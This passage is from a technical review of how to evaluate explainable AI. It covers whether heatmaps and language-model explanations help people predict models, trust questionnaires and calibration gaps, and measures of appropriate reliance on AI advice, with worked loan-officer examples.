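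A heatmap highlighted the part added to the curve. In the less faithful versions, the researchers moved the highlighted region sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the added part. Each participant saw one version throughout and made 20 predictions with feedback, then 20 without. The heatmap stayed on the screen during the test but could not reveal the answer, because it showed only where to look, not whether the curve had a peak or a valley there.

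| Faithfulness of the heatmap | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Participants who named the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Accuracy was reliably lower at 70% faithfulness than at 85% or 100%, so faithfulness does affect what people learn, at least here. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive: accuracy fell by 0.066, but the plausible range runs from a drop of 0.148 to a rise of 0.017. This is a problem for developers, because two competing explanation methods might well differ by about that much.

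Participants' accuracy hardly changed between 70% and 55%, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a drop of 0.10, or two more errors in 20 trials. They suggest that there is a threshold somewhere above 70%, below which further losses make little difference. But participants at 70% were already close to guessing, and a drop of 0.10 would have put them below chance. Accuracy may have stayed flat only because it could hardly get any lower.

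Individual scores also varied widely when the heatmaps were fully faithful. Of the 51 participants, 23 correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 outputs, while many of the others were near chance. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% faithful, nobody got more than 15 right. Less faithful heatmaps mostly reduced the number of people who learned to predict the model, and an evaluator who reported only the average would miss this.

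### What the artificial task leaves out

Baer and colleagues controlled faithfulness by removing most of what makes real explanations difficult. Their simulated AI was always right, so a heatmap faithful to it was also right about the task. A radiologist may face a model that relies on the scanner's tag, and a faithful heatmap would then highlight something medically irrelevant. This experiment doesn't show whether she would learn the model's rule or dismiss the heatmap.

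An 85% overlap with a known region doesn't determine a heatmap's other scores either, such as its comprehensiveness or infidelity. Real explanation methods make errors other than shifting the heatmap to one side. Radiologists also know a great deal about scans, which could help them notice a bad heatmap or find a reason to believe it.

Every participant had a heatmap, so the results can't show whether a 55% heatmap is worse than none. It may have drawn people's attention away from the right place, or added nothing. Each participant also saw heatmaps of the same quality in training and in the test, so the poor ones could have stopped people from learning the rule or from applying it. An evaluator could distinguish these last two possibilities by training everyone on fully faithful heatmaps and then testing some of them on worse ones.

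### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people spot a model's errors more easily when they can predict its output. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices using a model that added up a fixed amount for each feature. The researchers varied whether the model used two features or eight, and whether people saw the amounts, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. All versions gave the same rounded predictions for the ordinary apartments in the test, so differences in participants' behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

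In the first two experiments, participants guessed the model's price for each apartment before seeing that price. People who saw the amounts in the two-feature model made the smallest errors. People who saw all the amounts in the eight-feature model made the largest errors, doing worse even than people who saw no amounts. Showing how the model worked therefore helped people predict its prices only when it had two features.

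The study also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for each extra bathroom. People who had seen the amounts corrected this error less than people who hadn't. The second experiment, which reduced prices to typical American levels, had the same result. On ordinary apartments, people followed the small, visible model no more closely than the large, hidden one, although following either more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

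The other two experiments help explain why people failed to correct the error. In the third, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who then saw the amounts corrected the error about as much as those who didn't. In the fourth, the difference returned, but it was not reliable when a message pointed out the apartment's unusual layout. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself.

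They also suspect that the prediction question contributed. Someone who had just correctly guessed the model's inflated price had a high number in mind when she gave her own estimate. The fourth experiment found the difference even without the prediction question, so this can't be the whole explanation. The possible influence is still a good reason not to ask the same people to predict an output and then judge whether it is right.

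Predicting the model's price and noticing its error require different knowledge. A participant can predict the two-feature model's price just by applying the amounts for bathrooms and floor area, but to see that the price is wrong, she has to realise that a third bathroom adds much less than $350,000 to the price of a one-bedroom apartment. The visible amounts can help someone who is looking for faults, and the researchers used them to design apartments that the model would misprice. The participants were members of the public who were trying to value apartments, not find faults in the model. They used one simple type of model, and a professional valuer might do better.

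### Predicting a language model

Mayne and colleagues' Normalized Simulatability Gain uses other language models to predict a language model's behavior from its explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares language models with people as predictors. In the human part, 28 volunteers saw a general-knowledge question with GPT-4's yes-or-no answer and predicted its answer to a follow-up question. They then repeated the task with GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

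Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which would be a Normalized Simulatability Gain of only about 5%. With 100 predictions for each of seven types of follow-up, a change this small could be due to chance. The same people answered first without explanations, so practice may also have contributed.

The type of follow-up question made much more difference than the explanation. For three types, language models wrote their own questions, and each of the other four applied a particular kind of edit to the original question. The last column gives the average gain in percentage points for GPT-4.1, the stronger of two language-model judges, which answered a larger set of questions about the same model.

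| Follow-up question | People without explanations | People with explanations | Gain for GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds relevant facts | 76% | 82% | 1 |
| Replaces a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% | 20 |
| Changes a word such as "all" or "some" | 82% | 84% | 22 |
| Changes a condition to reverse the answer | 36% | 40% | 22 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | 17 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 19 |
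| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | 20 |

Some follow-ups are easy because the model tends to repeat its first answer. By Hong and Roth's count, someone who always predicted a repeat would be right on about 65% of the questions with added facts but only 47% of those with a changed condition. In one changed-condition example, GPT-4 had answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley, mainly because they are different objects with a different purpose. The follow-up was whether the Oscars could replace the pins if someone altered them to the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. GPT-4's explanation doesn't make clear how it would answer. Hase and Bansal's rule that half of the edits should change the output would make the two types of question easier to compare.

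Hong and Roth scored judges and people differently, so the judges' gains, which look much larger, can't be compared directly with people's. People had to guess every time, while a judge could decline, which counted as an error. Without GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, the judge GPT-4.1 made a prediction for 77% of the follow-up questions GPT-4 had written and was right on 86% of those. With the explanations, it made a prediction for 92% and was right on 88% of those. Its overall accuracy rose from 66% to 81%, mostly because it declined less often. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, its accuracy would have risen from about 78% to 85%, about half the reported gain.

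Language-model judges are not a good substitute for people in this test. Questions with added facts produced the largest gain for people and the smallest for GPT-4.1, which could already answer most of them without help. On the questions both answered, people and a language-model judge made the same yes-or-no prediction only about 60% of the time. A developer who chose test questions or explanations based on the judge's results could end up with ones that do little for users.

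### Feeling that one understands

Hong and Roth also asked people how confident they were in each prediction, on a scale from 1 to 5. Average confidence rose from 3.21 without explanations to 4.38 with them, while accuracy rose by two points. One participant reasoned that, because the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, the model would call police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of a persuasive detail leading people to a wrong prediction.

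People's ratings of explanations are no better a guide to whether they understand the model. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system gave its output. Participants rated the combined explanations among the best, although these didn't reliably improve their predictions of the system's output. For film reviews, rating an explanation 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in a participant's chance of predicting the next output correctly. Hase and Bansal therefore found no evidence of a relationship, though they couldn't rule out a modest one.

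Baer and colleagues compared ratings at different levels of faithfulness. With fully faithful heatmaps, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% and 55% faithfulness, participants' accuracy was close to guessing, but 40% and 37% still agreed. The correlation between ratings and accuracy ranged from 0.28 to 0.43 across questions with fully faithful heatmaps, but was mostly near zero with less faithful ones. The analysis was exploratory, and these correlations are imprecise because each group had only about 50 people. If the pattern holds, ratings are least informative when the explanation is poor, which is when evaluators most need to detect a problem.

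Ratings can still show whether people find an explanation pleasant or clear. To test whether people understand the model as well as they think, an evaluator can ask how confident they are in each prediction and check how often their most confident predictions are right. If an officer is sure about 40 predictions and gets 25 right, the explanations have left her overconfident.

### What a correct prediction leaves open

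Accurate predictions are good evidence that someone has learned something about a model, especially when she can't rely on knowledge of the subject, but they don't show what she has learned. After the test, Baer and colleagues asked participants to describe the pattern the AI used. Of the 23 people who had predicted at least 16 of 20 outputs with fully faithful heatmaps, only 12 named the peaks and valleys. Nine named something else, such as the overall trend, and two reported no pattern.

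Some of them may have known the rule but struggled to describe an abstract curve in words. Others may have learned to associate certain shapes under the highlight with an answer, without realising that the shape was the rule. Conversely, at 85% faithfulness, nine of the 17 people who named the rule predicted fewer than 16 outputs correctly. Since neither ability guarantees the other, an evaluator who needs staff to explain the model's decisions to customers should test whether they can do so.

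The choice of test cases matters as much for people as for language models. Suppose a loan model decides by debt alone, but an officer believes it decides by income. Most applicants with high incomes have little debt, so she might predict 90 of 100 ordinary decisions correctly. If the evaluator adds 20 applicants with high incomes and heavy debts, and the officer predicts the model will approve nearly all of them, her mistake becomes obvious. Faithfulness tests can help the evaluator choose such cases, because they identify the features the model uses.

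## Measuring how much people trust the model

A loan officer may be able to predict a model's decisions and still not trust it. Trust is an attitude, so researchers usually measure it by asking people how much they agree with statements about the system. These ratings alone don't show whether people trust the model too much or too little, so an evaluator also has to ask them how accurate they think it is and compare their answers with its actual accuracy.

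### The main questionnaires

In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published one of the most widely used trust questionnaires, designed for automated systems in general. It has 12 statements, five of which express distrust. Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire has 19 statements, divided into subscales that researchers can score separately. Hoffman and co-authors wrote two scales specifically for explainable AI, one about trust in the tool and one about satisfaction with the explanation.

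| Questionnaire | Some of the statements, paraphrased |
|---|---|
| Jian and co-authors | The system is dependable. I am confident in it. I am suspicious of what it does. Its actions will cause harm. |
| Trust in Automation | The system works reliably. It is hard to tell what it will do next. Automated systems generally work well. |
| Hoffman and co-authors, trust | The tool is predictable. I feel safe relying on it for the right answer. It does the task better than a novice would. |
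| Hoffman and co-authors, satisfaction | The explanation has enough detail. It seems complete. It is useful for what I want to do. |

People can be satisfied with an explanation that lowers their trust in the model. For example, a radiologist might be very satisfied with an explanation that shows her the model relies on the scanner's tag, but trust the model less because of it.

Subscales can show which part of trust an explanation affects. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) had 306 people judge loan applications with advice from an AI system. Some also had explanations, on a dashboard or through a chat window. The researchers used three subscales of the Trust in Automation questionnaire. People with a dashboard or a scripted chat rated the system as easier to understand and predict than people without explanations did, but their ratings of its competence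 and their overall trust were not reliably higher.

### What the scores measure

Researchers who validate a questionnaire usually start by checking whether people answer its statements consistently. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) used the Trust in AI Scale, a newer questionnaire with 30 statements, in a study of 418 people. Its consistency was high, at 0.92 out of a maximum of 1, but people could also answer consistently if the statements measured something other than trust, such as a general liking for technology.

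Distrust is harder to measure. Jian and co-authors treated it as the opposite of trust, so researchers commonly reverse the five distrust ratings and average all 12. Suppose a loan officer strongly agrees that a model is reliable and that it could harm some applicants. On a seven-point scale, she gives a 7 to all seven trust statements and all five distrust statements. Reversing the distrust ratings turns them into 1s, so her average is 4.5, close to the 4 of a colleague with no opinion.

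In 2024, Scharowski and co-authors tested the Jian scale and Hoffman's trust scale with 1,485 people, who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy versions of a chatbot and a self-driving car. Hoffman's scale performed well, while the Jian scale needed improvement. The researchers also found that trust and distrust were distinct and could coexist, so an evaluator who uses the Jian scale should report the trust and distrust statements separately.

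Scores also depend heavily on the person. In He and colleagues' study, overall trust in the AI system had a correlation of 0.77 with people's general tendency to trust automated systems. Both ratings came from the same questionnaire, which may have inflated the correlation. But Ventura and colleagues measured this tendency before participants had heard anything about the AI system. It was still the only one of their five control variables that reliably predicted the final questionnaire score. Each participant saw one of five sets of predictions, and which set they saw explained just 0.2% of the variation in scores. In a small study, one group could report more trust because it happened to contain more trusting people.

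People may not separate the concepts that researchers want to measure. Ventura and colleagues also asked participants to rate how much they trusted each prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was. The correlations between these ratings ranged from 0.87 to 0.93. Participants may have thought the three questions meant much the same, or found it easier to move all three sliders together.

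### Comparing trust with accuracy

Suppose two groups of loan officers use the same model, which is right 70% of the time, but only one group sees explanations. On a questionnaire, both groups rate their trust at 5.5 out of 7 on average. The evaluator then asks how many of the model's next 100 decisions will be right. The officers without explanations say 70 on average, and those with explanations say 95.

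calibration gap = estimated accuracy − actual accuracy

The gap is zero for the first group and 25 points for the second, so the second group is far too confident. The two groups' trust ratings can still match because each officer decides for herself what a 5.5 means. An officer who expects little from software might give that rating to a model she thinks is right 70% of the time.

Individual errors can also cancel out in a group's average. If half of the officers without explanations had said 95 and the other half 45, their average would still have been 70, although each officer would have been wrong by 25 points. The evaluator should therefore also report the average size of the gap, ignoring whether it is positive or negative.

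To learn whether people can tell which decisions to doubt, a researcher has to ask them about each decision. Suppose the model gets 14 of 20 decisions right. One officer gives every decision a 70% chance of being right. A second officer says 82% for each of the 14 correct decisions and 42% for each of the six wrong ones. Both average 70%, so neither has a calibration gap, but only the second officer would know where to look for errors. Her estimates are 40 points higher for right decisions than for wrong ones, and this difference is a simple measure of what Lee and See call resolution.

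The Brier score combines the two properties in one number. It counts a right decision as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and averages the squared distance between each estimate and the result:

Brier score = average of (estimate − result)²

Lower is better. The first officer scores 0.21 and the second 0.08.

The question has to specify which decisions the estimate is about. A model with a long-run accuracy of 70% will often get anywhere from 9 to 12 of 15 cases right, or 60% to 80%. If the evaluator uses those 15 cases as the benchmark, an officer who correctly believes that the model's long-run accuracy is 70% could seem ten points too confident or too cautious.

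### Expectations and experience

Ventura and colleagues tested whether calibration depends more on what people hear about a model beforehand or on the predictions they see. Members of the British public assessed a model that classified skin lesions as melanoma or harmless moles. The researchers told everyone the model's overall accuracy but varied the rest of the introduction across five groups. One group saw no example predictions. Three groups saw two examples, which were both confident in one group, both unconfident in another, and one of each in the third. The fifth group also saw one of each and was told that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the model's answer considerably.

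Each participant then saw 15 lesions, with the model's melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was likely to be, and a heatmap. The model's accuracy differed between the five sets of lesions.

People who had learned about the effect of small distortions trusted the predictions about six points more, on a 100-point scale, than people who had seen no examples. Their estimates of accuracy were also about six points higher. The warning about this weakness might not have caused the increase in trust, because people who saw the same kinds of example without the warning fell in between and did not differ reliably from either group.

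The researchers then calculated how far each person's ratings were from the model's measured performance. The set of lesions explained about 31% of the variation in this distance for trust in individual predictions and 33% for accuracy estimates. The introduction explained only about another 3% in each case. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the predictions people see matter more than what they hear beforehand.

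The difference is probably much smaller than these figures suggest, because the calibration score itself depends on how well the model did on each set. Suppose the model gets 9 of 15 lesions right in one set and 12 of 15 in another, and everyone estimates 75% whatever they see. People with the first set are wrong by 15 points and people with the second by 5. The set then explains all the variation in calibration, even though nobody has noticed how well the model did. In the raw ratings, which don't have this problem, the set of lesions explained 6% to 7% of the variation and the introduction explained about another 5%.

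The study found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 lesions. However, the researchers couldn't get reliable results from their statistical models of calibration over time, so they could only check whether trust itself changed, and it changed very little. The participants never saw the correct diagnoses. A doctor who receives biopsy results might learn when to doubt the model, but these participants had only the image and the scores on the screen to go on.

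The researchers also converted scores on the Trust in AI Scale to a range from 0 to 1 to compare them with the model's accuracy. A rating of 4 out of 5 becomes 0.75, but the questionnaire doesn't define a 4 as meaning that the model is right 75% of the time. People's direct estimates of accuracy are easier to interpret.

### Whether explanations raise trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined the results of 90 studies from 2017 to 2024. The average correlation between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it was about 0.20. They call this moderate in the abstract, but it is weak by the scale they use in the text. A correlation of that size would mean that explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust.

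The results also varied a great deal. Atf and Lewis estimate that 78% of the variation between studies came from real differences between them rather than chance. Judging by the spread they report, the correlation in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.4. The average of 0.20 is therefore little help in predicting what a particular explanation will do.

A positive correlation is not evidence that the trust is deserved, because the calculation doesn't include how well each system performed. Suppose loan officers think a model is right 75% of the time, and explanations raise their estimate to 85%. If the model is right 90% of the time, their calibration has improved. If it is right 60% of the time, their overconfidence has grown from 15 points to 25. Both cases would contribute a positive correlation to the meta-analysis.

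A good explanation of a bad model should reduce trust. Atf and Lewis quote Rudin and co-authors' point that interpretable models can lead to distrust as well as trust, because they let users decide which is appropriate. A study in which an explanation rightly reduced trust would lower the average correlation, even though the explanation worked. Atf and Lewis recommend that designers work on making systems trustworthy instead of trying to increase trust.

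The correlation also does not show that explanations caused the trust. When the same people rate both a system's explainability and their trust in it, those who like the system for some other reason may rate it highly on both.

### Ratings and behaviour

People don't always act on the trust they report. Ventura and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Abbaspour Onari and co-authors, who found that whether people's behaviour matched their stated trust could depend on how they interacted with the system and how the researchers presented the risks.

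He and colleagues measured both in their loan study. Participants judged ten applications on their own, then saw the AI system's advice and could change each answer. The system was right on seven of the ten. People who reported more overall trust agreed with it more often (a correlation of 0.25). They were less likely to keep their own right answer when the advice was wrong (−0.20), but slightly more likely to give up a wrong answer when the advice was right (0.15). These two effects largely cancelled out, and when people had initially disagreed with the system, their trust had almost no relationship with how often their final answers were right (0.03).

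These correlations are small, perhaps partly because the behaviour was hard to measure. The system gave wrong advice only three times, so each person had at most three chances to keep a right answer when the system advised a wrong one. The correlations also combine data from people who used different interfaces, and the interface could have affected both trust and behaviour.

Comparing the groups shows more clearly how a questionnaire can miss a problem. The group that could ask a chat assistant based on GPT-4 about the explanations gave slightly, but not reliably, lower trust ratings than the other groups with explanations. But when the advice was wrong, they kept their own right answers only 11% of the time on average, compared with 29% for people who had a dashboard and 57% for people without explanations. The researchers recruited this group later as a follow-up, so some of the difference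 could be due to the people rather than the assistant. Even so, a developer who looked only at the trust ratings would have had no reason to suspect that over-reliance was highest in this group.

Researchers still publish studies that measure trust only through people's ratings. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts and heatmaps from seven applications, such as credit risk and finding faults in circuit boards. Each person saw every image once on its own and once with an explanation written by GPT-5.6 Sol. The text raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale. Trust in the model's prediction, measured with a single statement, rose from 3.76 to 4.01. An earlier sample of 63 people, who read explanations by GPT-4o, showed similar increases.

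Truss and colleagues calculate that nearly all of the increase in trust went together with the increase in perceived understanding. They acknowledge that the text may have helped people understand the images, or may have sounded logical enough to make them feel that they understood. The researchers can't tell which happened, because participants didn't answer questions about the models, look for errors or make decisions with the models' help.

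The researchers also instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to include relevant improvements in accuracy in the text explaining the images. The explanation for the circuit board stated that heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in an earlier study. Readers could reasonably trust the model more after learning this, even if they still couldn't interpret the heatmap. To separate this effect from the effect of explaining the images, the researchers could have shown another group the accuracy figures without the rest of the text.

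Truss and colleagues recommend that developers use comprehension checks, error-detection tasks and measures of reliance to test explanations intended for high-stakes uses. These tests would also have improved their own study.

### When a questionnaire is worth using

A trust questionnaire is useful when the evaluator wants to know about the attitude itself. If a bank lets its loan officers choose whether to use a model and most of them ignore it, usage records won't show why. The officers may distrust the model, lack the time to use it or find the screen confusing. The subscales of the Trust in Automation questionnaire can also help explain any distrust, since one covers the developers' intentions. Officers who think the model performs poorly may change their minds after seeing its record, but that might do little to reassure those who suspect that the bank bought the model to replace them.

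Questionnaires are also good for tracking the same people's trust over time, for example before and after the model makes a serious mistake. Each person's later answers are compared with their own earlier ones, so differences in how trusting people are matter less. If the evaluator has to compare different groups instead, she can measure participants' general tendency to trust automation before they see the model and adjust for it in the analysis.

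She should use a published questionnaire in full, because its validation results may not apply if she drops or rewords statements. She should also ask the accuracy questions alongside it, which adds only a minute or two, to tell whether a change in trust has improved calibration.

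## Measuring whether people rely on the model appropriately

Reliance is a behavior, so evaluators can measure it by recording the decisions people make with the model's advice, comparing them with the correct answers, and counting how often people follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Researchers have derived at least a dozen measures from these counts, and the same person can appear to rely on the model appropriately by one measure and too much by another.

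### Eight possible outcomes

In most of these experiments, people answer a question on their own, see the model's advice, and then give a final answer. Having to answer first can change how people treat the advice, but without a first answer the evaluator can't tell whether the advice changed anything. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations.

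Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 old applications and judges whether each applicant repaid. The bank already knows who did. On her own, the officer is right about 60 applicants, and the model is right about 80.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Cases | What the officer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 48 | Kept a right answer that the model shared |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Dropped a right answer that the model shared |
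| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 | Resisted a harmful correction |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Accepted a harmful correction |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 24 | Accepted a useful correction |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | Refused a useful correction |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Dropped a wrong answer that the model shared |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Kept a wrong answer that the model shared |

Her final accuracy is 48 + 6 + 24 = 78. The advice helped her a lot, but she would have got 80 right by accepting all of it. The two-point difference comes from the 44 cases where she and the model disagreed at first, in which she rejected six harmful corrections and eight useful ones. If she never changes an answer that the model shares, she can beat the model only by rejecting more harmful corrections than useful ones.

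### Agreement, switching and over-reliance

The simplest measures ignore whether the advice was right:

agreement fraction = final answers that match the advice / all cases = 86/100 = 86%

switch fraction = changes to the model's answer / initial disagreements = 30/44 = 68%

An officer who never looked at the advice would still agree with it in 56 cases, so a high agreement fraction is weak evidence of reliance. The switch fraction excludes those cases, but it counts the six harmful changes the same as the 24 useful ones.

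Many studies therefore separate right advice from wrong advice:

over-reliance = wrong advice accepted / all wrong advice = 14/20 = 70%

under-reliance = right advice rejected / all right advice = 8/80 = 10%

In eight of the 14 cases behind the 70% over-reliance, the wrong answer the officer accepted was also her own first answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object to the measure because it counts such cases. They see a large ethical difference between a person who made a mistake because of the model's advice and one who would have made it anyway. The eight cases may still matter to the bank, because the model's agreement could have stopped the officer from rechecking her answer.

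Studies also use "over-reliance" for different calculations. Raees and Papangelis give a formula that counts only the cases where someone changes a right first answer to a wrong one, then divides by all initial disagreements. For the officer, this is 6/44, or 14%. Dividing the same six cases by the 12 harmful corrections she received gives 50%. A reader who sees only the percentage, whether 14%, 50% or 70%, can't compare it with the figure from another study.

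If the answers are numbers, such as the price of a house, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers then use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| / |advice − first answer|

Someone who first estimates $200,000, sees advice of $300,000 and settles on $240,000 has a weight of advice of 0.4. Like the switch fraction, this measure doesn't show whether changing the estimate was a good idea.

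### Correcting mistakes and keeping right answers

Schemmer and colleagues propose two measures that use only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ in correctness:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = useful corrections accepted / useful corrections offered = 24/32 = 0.75

relative self-reliance (RSR) = harmful corrections resisted / harmful corrections offered = 6/12 = 0.50

The officer corrected three-quarters of the mistakes that the model could have helped her with, and kept half of the right answers that it contradicted. The second proportion is her relative self-reliance. In a study by He and colleagues, it was only 11% for people with a GPT-4 chat assistant.

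The two measures leave out all four combinations in which the person's first answer matches the model's advice. Schemmer and colleagues argue that if the final answer also matches, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the model or on their own judgement. They would call it collaboration, not reliance, if the person then rejected the shared answer.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists studies that report the two halves of appropriate reliance separately, add them, divide one by the other or treat them as a pair. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which tested people's use of advice from language models, divides the share of useful corrections accepted by the share of harmful ones accepted. The officer's ratio is 0.75/0.50 = 1.5. But someone who accepted 3% of useful corrections and 1% of harmful ones would get a ratio of 3 while ignoring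 nearly all of the model's advice. Reporting the two shares as a pair is safer because it would show that both are low.

Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Half saw only the model's advice, and the other half also saw the words that LIME identified as influencing it. Relative AI reliance was 38.9% with these explanations and 29.6% without them, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Relative self-reliance was 69.5% with explanations and 71.9% without, which could easily be chance.

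People without explanations accepted 29.6% of useful corrections and 28.1% of harmful ones. They were reluctant to change their answers at all and hardly distinguished between right and wrong advice. The researchers take the 71.9% of harmful corrections these people resisted as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice, but the similar acceptance rates suggest otherwise. With explanations, people accepted 38.9% of useful corrections and 30.6% of harmful ones. That gap is wider, but each rate has a standard error of about three points, so the experiment can't establish that explanations made people better at telling the advice apart.

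The choice of reviews also affects what the accuracy figures mean. The model was right on 86% of reviews in general, but each participant saw eight reviews on which it was right and eight on which it was wrong. This gave the researchers enough cases of wrong advice to measure how participants responded to it. It also meant that rejecting useful corrections lowered participants' accuracy much less than it would in ordinary use, where someone who accepted all the model's advice would be right about 86% of the time.

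An evaluator who keeps the model's normal error rate will usually have few cases in which the model is wrong. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, point out that measures such as RAIR and RSR are less precise because they use only some of the cases. The officer's RSR is based on 12 cases. Even assuming her habits didn't change, her underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.75.

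### Telling right advice from wrong

An explanation can raise relative AI reliance simply by making people more willing to accept advice, or raise relative self-reliance by making them less willing. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw only which features mattered, but lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. The two comparisons use different groups, but we would expect this pattern if examples made people accept more advice, both correct and incorrect.

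Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people notice faint signals, separates the officer's willingness to accept advice from her ability to tell right advice from wrong. It assumes that each piece of advice gives her an impression of how likely it is to be right, and that she accepts the advice when this impression exceeds some threshold. Right advice makes a better impression on average, but some wrong advice makes a better impression than some right advice.

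Let H be the share of useful corrections she accepts and F the share of harmful ones. Then:

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.75) is about 0.67. Sensitivity is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average impressions that right and wrong advice make on the person. At zero, she can't tell right advice from wrong. Bias describes her threshold for accepting advice, and a negative value means she leans towards accepting.

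The officer's sensitivity is 0.67 − 0 = 0.67 and her bias is −0.34. Now suppose the bank tries out two new kinds of explanation on the same 100 applications:

| | Useful corrections accepted | Harmful corrections accepted | Sensitivity | Bias | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current system | 24 of 32 | 6 of 12 | 0.67 | −0.34 | 78 |
| With a confident summary | 28 of 32 | 8 of 12 | 0.72 | −0.79 | 80 |
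| With a list of unusual facts | 28 of 32 | 4 of 12 | 1.58 | −0.36 | 84 |

The confident summary raises the officer's accuracy by two points, although she is hardly any better at recognising wrong advice. She accepts more advice, both right and wrong, and this helps because the model offers 32 useful corrections and only 12 harmful ones. If harmful corrections outnumbered useful ones, the same change would reduce her accuracy. The list of unusual facts leaves her about as willing to accept advice as before but makes her much better at choosing which advice to accept. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2025) argues that researchers often conflate how people rely on a model with how good their decisions are. In the case of the summary, the accuracy gain alone would not show that the officer was accepting more advice with little improvement in her ability to judge it.

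In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in words raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But whether the advice was right or wrong made no detectable difference to the explanations' effect on whether people followed it. The paper's tests can't rule out a small difference, but it warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

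The evaluator should calculate sensitivity only from cases where the officer initially disagreed with the model. Suppose she ignored the model and kept all her first answers. Her final answers would match 48 of the 80 pieces of right advice and 8 of the 20 pieces of wrong advice, giving a sensitivity of 0.51. That number would reflect her knowledge of lending, since she never considered the advice. The formula also fails if she accepts all or none of the corrections of one kind, because z is then infinite. Researchers often add half a case to each count to avoid this, but with only three or four harmful corrections, the result depends heavily on the adjustment.

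### What the best possible user would achieve

Perfect reliance would mean scoring 1 on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, but this may be impossible. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which a person could learn to recognise, from random ones. If all of a model's errors were random and it was more accurate than the officer, her best strategy would be to accept all its advice, which would make her relative self-reliance zero.

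*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares people with an imaginary rational user who has the same information and knows how often the advice is right in each kind of case. It scores decisions by their payoff, so a researcher can count approving a bad loan as worse than refusing a good one. For the officer, each right answer is worth one point.

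Suppose 36 of the 44 disagreements concern employees, and the model is right about 30 of these. The other eight concern self-employed applicants, and the model is right about only two. The officer can see from each file whether the applicant is an employee or self-employed.

| | What the user does when she and the model disagree | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | Accepts all advice, because the model is more accurate on average | 80 |
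| Rational benchmark | Accepts advice on employees and keeps her own answer on the self-employed | 84 |
| Mis-reliant benchmark | Uses the same information but accepts advice exactly as often as the officer, 30 times | 80 |
| The officer | Accepts 24 useful and 6 harmful corrections | 78 |

To get the mis-reliant benchmark, the rational user uses her 30 acceptances on employees, for whom the advice is most often right, and gets 25 of those cases right. She has to reject the advice for everyone else. Rejecting it is right for only one of the remaining six employees and for six of the eight self-employed applicants. With the 48 cases where the officer and the model were both right from the start, she makes 80 correct decisions.

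The officer's shortfall of six then splits into two parts:

reliance loss = rational benchmark − mis-reliant benchmark = 84 − 80 = 4

discrimination loss = mis-reliant benchmark − actual result = 80 − 78 = 2

The officer loses four points by accepting advice too rarely and two by accepting it in the wrong cases. She accepted six of the 12 harmful corrections, but so would the rational user, who has no way to recognise the model's errors on employees. The officer's relative self-reliance of 0.50 therefore matches the rational user's. Her relative AI reliance is 0.75, below the rational user's 30/32, or 0.94. If the bank looked only at the harmful corrections and trained her to be more sceptical, her decisions would probably get worse.

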